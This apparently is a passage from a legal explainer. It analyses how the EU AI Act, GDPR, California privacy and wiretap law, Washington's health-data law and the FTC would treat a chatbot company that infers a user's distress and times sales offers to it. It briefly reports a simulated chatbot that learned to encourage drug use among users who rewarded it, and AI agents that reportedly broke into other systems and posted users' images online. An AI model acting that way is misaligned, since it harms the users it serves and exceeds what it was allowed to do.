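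The definition also covers intentions, so a misuse probe on a voice assistant could count as emotion recognition if it relied on how people sound. But it does not cover physical states such as pain and fatigue (Covington, 2025). A company could therefore infer from Jonas's voice that he was exhausted, and time an offer accordingly, without using emotion recognition as the Act defines it. Such a system might instead fall under the Act's rules on biometric categorisation. *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes biometric categorisation as sorting people into categories by their biometric data. Estimating a user's age from their voice would be a clearer example of this.

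### Work and education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that breach the Act's bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

The ban protects workers but not customers. Covington cites an example from the guidelines in which a call centre uses voice recognition to track its customers' emotions, which the ban does not cover. The call centre may not use the same software to track the emotions of the employees who answer the calls. Since a call includes both voices, it would have to make sure that the system analyses only the customer's. The ban would therefore not have covered Budapest Bank's analysis of its callers, although that analysis broke the GDPR.

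An employer in the EU could not give programmers a voice assistant that scores their frustration from how they sound, but the Commission's reading of the ban would allow one that scores it from typed messages. Google's analysis of its programmers' messages and Anthropic's mood classification of its own employees both used text, so the ban would not have covered either, even in Europe. An employer also cannot justify voice monitoring as care for staff, because the Commission's guidelines read the medical and safety exception narrowly and exclude from it general stress monitoring and systems that look for burnout.

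From a worker's point of view, the distinction between voice and text is hard to defend. The Act's recitals justify the ban by citing the weak scientific basis of emotion recognition, differences between cultures and the employer's power over staff. All three concerns also apply to text. A manager who receives a list of frustrated employees has the same power over them whether the list is based on their voices or their messages.

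### The duty to tell people

Emotion recognition is mostly legal outside workplaces and schools, but Article 50(3) requires a company that uses it to inform the people exposed to it. Addleshaw Goddard says the company must do this by the time they first encounter the system. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* adds that the duty also covers later analysis, such as scoring stored recordings, and that a written notice, an icon or a spoken announcement can each be enough.

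No such duty applies to a typed chatbot if its distress score isn't emotion recognition. Under Article 50(1), the provider must make sure Jonas knows he is talking to an AI system, but nothing in Article 50 would require anyone to tell him that the system scores his distress. He would have to learn that from the privacy notice the GDPR requires.

Any emotion recognition system that the Act does not ban is also high-risk, according to William Fry's *Part 2* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft guidelines on Article 50. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs and allow for human oversight. For a voice-based distress score, these duties could be more useful than a notice, because the company would have to measure how often the score is wrong.

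An amendment in July 2026 delayed these duties but left the existing bans in place. The law firm Cooley identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July. The relevant dates are now as follows.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerability, and inferring emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 |
| Fines for breaking these bans | 2 August 2025 |
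| Notice of emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |

The notice duty started on its original date, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirms.

### Manipulation and vulnerability

Two other bans apply to text as well as voice, because they concern what a system does to people, whatever data it uses. Suppose again that the company offers Jonas a subscription within an hour of a high distress score.

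Article 5(1)(a) bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Jonas can see the offer, so it isn't subliminal. But he doesn't know that his distress triggered it, and timing an offer for when someone's judgement is poor could count as manipulative. The argument for manipulation would be stronger if the assistant also steered the conversation, for example by hinting that only subscribers get proper support.

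The technique must also distort behaviour by appreciably impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made. This would be nearly impossible to show for Jonas alone. A company would have better evidence if it compared offers made at random times with offers made after high scores. If 2% of users accept at random times and 6% accept after a high score, the timing probably changed some decisions. However, distressed users might want the product more, so the company would need to compare offers made to equally distressed users at different times.

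Significant harm is the hardest element to establish. A €20 monthly subscription that Jonas can cancel is an annoyance rather than significant harm. Purchases that put him in debt could be enough, as could an assistant talking him out of seeing a doctor to keep him chatting.

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The ban requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. Jonas's wife has left him and he can't sleep, but it isn't clear that this makes him vulnerable in the legal sense. Under the Commission's guidelines, loneliness and similar troubles that can affect anyone don't count, but exploiting them may still fall under the manipulation ban. The result might be different if Jonas had long-term depression that amounted to a disability, or if he were 14 or deeply in debt.

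Neither ban requires intent if the system has the prohibited effect, although the manipulation ban requires a purposefully manipulative technique. According to the guidelines, a system can learn such techniques in training, including from human feedback. Williams and colleagues' simulated chatbot learned to encourage drug use among the users who rewarded it. If a real product did the same, the company could not defend itself just by saying that nobody had designed the behaviour. Harm to health would also be easier to prove than harm from an unwanted subscription.

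An older consumer law, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, may suit Jonas's case better. It bans aggressive selling, and one factor it lists is whether the seller knowingly exploits a misfortune serious enough to impair the buyer's judgement. A logged score of 0.87 would be evidence that the company knew. A court would still have to find that the company put pressure on Jonas, and a single polite offer might not count as pressure.

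The AI Act therefore probably doesn't cover the offer to Jonas. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a practice the Act doesn't ban can still be illegal under the GDPR. Here, the GDPR would probably require Jonas's explicit consent.

### California's right to see an inference

If Jonas lived in Sacramento, his main protection would be the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), which applies to larger businesses and to those that trade in personal data. The law's definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws "to create a profile about a consumer", such as inferences about psychological trends, predispositions and attitudes.

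The law gives people access to information that a business has "collected". At first it was unclear whether this included inferences the business had generated itself, since a business could argue that it had not collected its own conclusions. *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022), issued by the state's Attorney General, rejected that argument because the right covers information collected "about" a person, not just information collected from them. Such opinions don't bind courts, but courts usually give them considerable weight.

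Under the opinion, a business must disclose an inference if it uses the inference to create a profile and drew it from the kinds of information that the law lists, which include online activity and electronic information. Bonta and Lee give the example of a business that works out a nine-digit postcode to deliver a parcel and then deletes it. The business doesn't have to disclose that inference because it doesn't use it to predict anything about the customer.

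Jonas's score clearly meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second depends on how the company uses it. The score is part of a profile if the company uses it to time sales offers, but probably not if the company uses it to trigger a crisis line and then deletes it. The weekly chart is harder to classify. The company keeps a year of scores beside Jonas's account number, and each describes his state of mind, but the company might say that it uses them only to compare versions of its model. Even if the scores aren't part of a profile, they might still be personal information under the general definition, which covers anything a business could reasonably link to a person.

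The company could not avoid disclosure merely by calling its probe a trade secret. Bonta and Lee write that an algorithm may be secret, but the business must normally disclose its result for one person. The company could keep the probe's weights secret but would have to give Jonas his score of 0.87. If it believed the score itself was a trade secret, it would have to explain why, and prove it if challenged. Jonas could normally expect an answer within 45 days, or 90 if the company needed more time.

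The right to delete data is narrower because it covers only information that a business collected *from* a person. The company could therefore use the same wording that gives Jonas access to an inference to argue for keeping it. He could have his messages deleted, but the company might refuse to delete the score. Since 2023 he has also had a right to correct inaccurate information, but as in Europe, it is unclear what makes a probability inaccurate.

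### Sensitive data and the company's own offers

Californians can limit how a business uses their sensitive personal information. The definition includes information that a business collects and analyses about someone's health, but it doesn't mention emotions. A suicide-risk score would count as health information, a score for frustration with a deleted file would not, and a distress score might. The definition also includes the contents of emails and text messages, unless the business is the intended recipient. A chatbot company could argue that it is the intended recipient of everything users type to its chatbot.

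If the score isn't sensitive, Jonas has little power to stop the offers. He can opt out of the sale of his data and of sharing it for advertising across different companies' services, but the company does neither when it uses its own score to advertise its own subscription. A European could end the same offers simply by objecting to direct marketing.

California's newer rules on automated decisions don't help Jonas either. The state's privacy agency adopted them in July 2025 and they took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. From then on, a business that lets software replace human judgement in a significant decision must give notice first, explain the logic on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. Significant decisions concern loans, housing, education, employment and healthcare. The rules would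 cover a lender that rejected Jonas because of his distress score, but they exclude advertising, so they wouldn't cover the subscription offer.

The same regulations may require the company to assess the risks of its probe. Businesses must complete a risk assessment before processing sensitive data or using personal data to train emotion-recognition technology, and have until the end of 2027 to assess activities that began before 2026. The rule lists emotion recognition alongside facial recognition and other tools for profiling people by their physical or biological characteristics, so a company could argue that, as in the EU, the term excludes a probe trained on text. But the regulations don't limit the term to biometric data as explicitly as the AI Act does.

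### State laws on health and neural data

Washington's My Health My Data Act, which most businesses have had to follow since March 2024, fits inferred distress better than the CCPA does. It covers information that identifies someone's mental health status, including data a business infers from non-health information with algorithms or machine learning. Its definition of "collect" also includes inferring. If Jonas lived in Seattle and his score counted as mental health data, the company would need his consent to create it for any purpose beyond providing the service he asked for. He could also sue over the score under the state's consumer protection law, which he could not do under the CCPA.

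A California law on medical confidentiality covers information about a user's "inferred or diagnosed" mental health disorder, but only if the service markets itself as helping with mental health. It could apply to a therapy app, but is unlikely to apply to a general assistant that happens to detect distress.

California added neural data to its list of sensitive information in 2025, but the law doesn't cover a chat model's activations, because they come from an artificial neural network. The law defines neural data as measurements of a person's own nervous system and excludes anything inferred from non-neural information.

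### Wiretap suits over chatbots

People who can't sue over a score under the CCPA have instead sued under a 1967 California wiretap law. It bans reading a message in transit, or helping someone else do so, without the consent of everyone in the conversation. Successful plaintiffs can receive $5,000 per violation without proving a financial loss.

If Jonas talks directly to the company's own chatbot, the company is a party to the conversation and can't eavesdrop on it. But if he talks to his bank through a chatbot that the company runs for the bank, he may think that only the bank receives his messages, so the court has to decide whether the company is merely the bank's tool or a third party listening in.

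Federal judges in California have used two tests to decide whether a vendor that records a company's users is a separate listener or merely the company's tool. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the court compared software that recorded website visits to a tape recorder held by the site's owner, because the vendor had not used the recordings for itself. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge asked whether the vendor was *capable* of using the data for its own ends, even if it had never done so. *Ambriz v. Google* (2025) applied the capability test to Google's AI system for other companies' call centres, since Google could allegedly use the calls to improve its models. A suit against ConverseNow, whose voice assistant took pizza orders, also survived an early challenge in 2025. The customer alleged that ConverseNow used calls to improve its own products. The Google and ConverseNow rulings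 let the claims proceed but did not establish that the companies had broken the law.

The vendor's use of distress scores could decide such a case. If the vendor scored the bank's customers only for the bank, and neither its contract nor its software let it do anything else, it would resemble the tape recorder. If it logged the scores to compare versions of its own model, it would be using the conversations for itself. Under the capability test, storing the activations could be enough, because the vendor could run new probes on them at any time for its own purposes.

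The vendor could still argue that it read nothing in transit, since it has to receive a message before its model can compute activations. In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center* (2025), a judge accepted a similar argument about data a clinic's website sent to Meta, and called the wiretap law a mess. The argument would work best for firms that analyse saved transcripts, such as Gutenberg, and is weaker for a probe that scores a message before the bank has received it. The vendor would have a safer defence if customers agreed to a clear notice that it scores their emotions.

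Federal law and most states require the consent of only one party, so the bank's agreement would usually be enough there.

### What the Federal Trade Commission has asked

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which applies even in states without a privacy law. In September 2025, it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to explain how their chatbots affect children and teenagers (FTC, 2025). The orders were part of a study with no specific law enforcement purpose.

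The questions in the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) cover much more than children. The order required companies to describe every type of summary or inference they generate from conversations and then collect, use or store. For each type, they had to give its purpose, how long they keep it, who can access it, which outsiders receive it, and whether users can delete it. Companies also had to say whether they assign profiles to users based on what the users write. The order counts inferred data as personal information, and its definition of a companion product is broad enough to include general assistants that offer emotional support or advice.

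A company that logged distress scores from activations would have had to disclose them in its answers. The public may never learn of such logging, however, because the FTC will report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form. The order covers only the companies that received it, which did not include Anthropic.

The FTC, which is also studying the industry, confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Washenko (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, reported that the FTC had subpoenaed both companies by mid-October. Much of the concern is about AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. Deutscher (2026), in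 *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks*, adds that OpenAI's agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on other websites at least 53 times, and suggests that the FTC may also be interested in how OpenAI handles health data. Neither the FTC nor these reports mention scores inferred from activations.

If the FTC did find Jonas's score, the company's promises would matter most. A company deceives people if it misleads them about something that would affect their choices. In 2023, the FTC ordered the online therapy company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for sharing users' health information with advertising platforms after promising to keep it private. A chatbot company that promised never to use conversations for marketing and then used distress scores to market to users would be in a similar position.

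If the company made no false promise, the FTC would have to show that the practice was unfair, meaning that it caused a substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh. Jonas can't avoid a score he doesn't know about, but the harm from one subscription is small. The FTC can add up small harms to many people, so its case would be stronger against a company that did this to a million users.

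Besides requiring payment, the FTC can order a company to delete models. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the face recognition models it had built with users' photos. A similar order could force a company to delete a distress probe as well as the scores it produced. Jonas could not bring such a case himself, because only the FTC can enforce this law.

### When the company is sold

A company can also sell its records. In the bankruptcy of the chatbot company Character.AI, the Justice Department's bankruptcy office has asked for an ombudsman to advise the court on whether and how the company may sell the data of its 12 million monthly users. According to *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), the office found the privacy policy ambiguous and noted that the company had updated it while looking for a buyer. The chatbot told users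 that it would not share their conversations without permission. In its order to chatbot companies, the FTC specifically asks about statements made through the chatbot, so such assurances could become evidence of deception.

The reported concerns cover chats and personal data but don't mention activation scores. A log of distress scores with account numbers could be sold along with the chats and personal data, and it would be much quicker to search than millions of conversations. A buyer would normally have to follow the old privacy policy, so users' protection would depend on that policy's terms.

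### The same score in three places

In a state without a privacy statute, the attorney general can usually still act under laws against unfair or deceptive practices. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI under such laws, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*). The table assumes that a company logs a distress score by account for a user who types their messages, and uses the score to time offers of its own subscription.

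| | European Union | California | A state without a privacy statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The company must explain the purposes, legal basis and retention period. | The company must state the categories of data and their purposes when it collects them, or earlier. | There is no general duty, but the company must not mislead users. |
| Access | Users can get a copy of the score in a form they can understand. | Users can get the score because it is part of a profile, but not the probe's weights. | Users have no general right to see it. |
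| Objection | Users can stop the marketing at any time, and the company probably needs consent first. | Users can stop the sale of the score, but can limit its use for the company's own offers only if it is sensitive data. | Users depend on the company's settings, or can stop using the chatbot. |
| Remedy | Users can complain to a regulator, which can impose fines, or sue for compensation. | State authorities can seek penalties, but users can't sue under the privacy act over the score. | The FTC or the state's attorney general can act, and some states let users sue over deceptive practices. |
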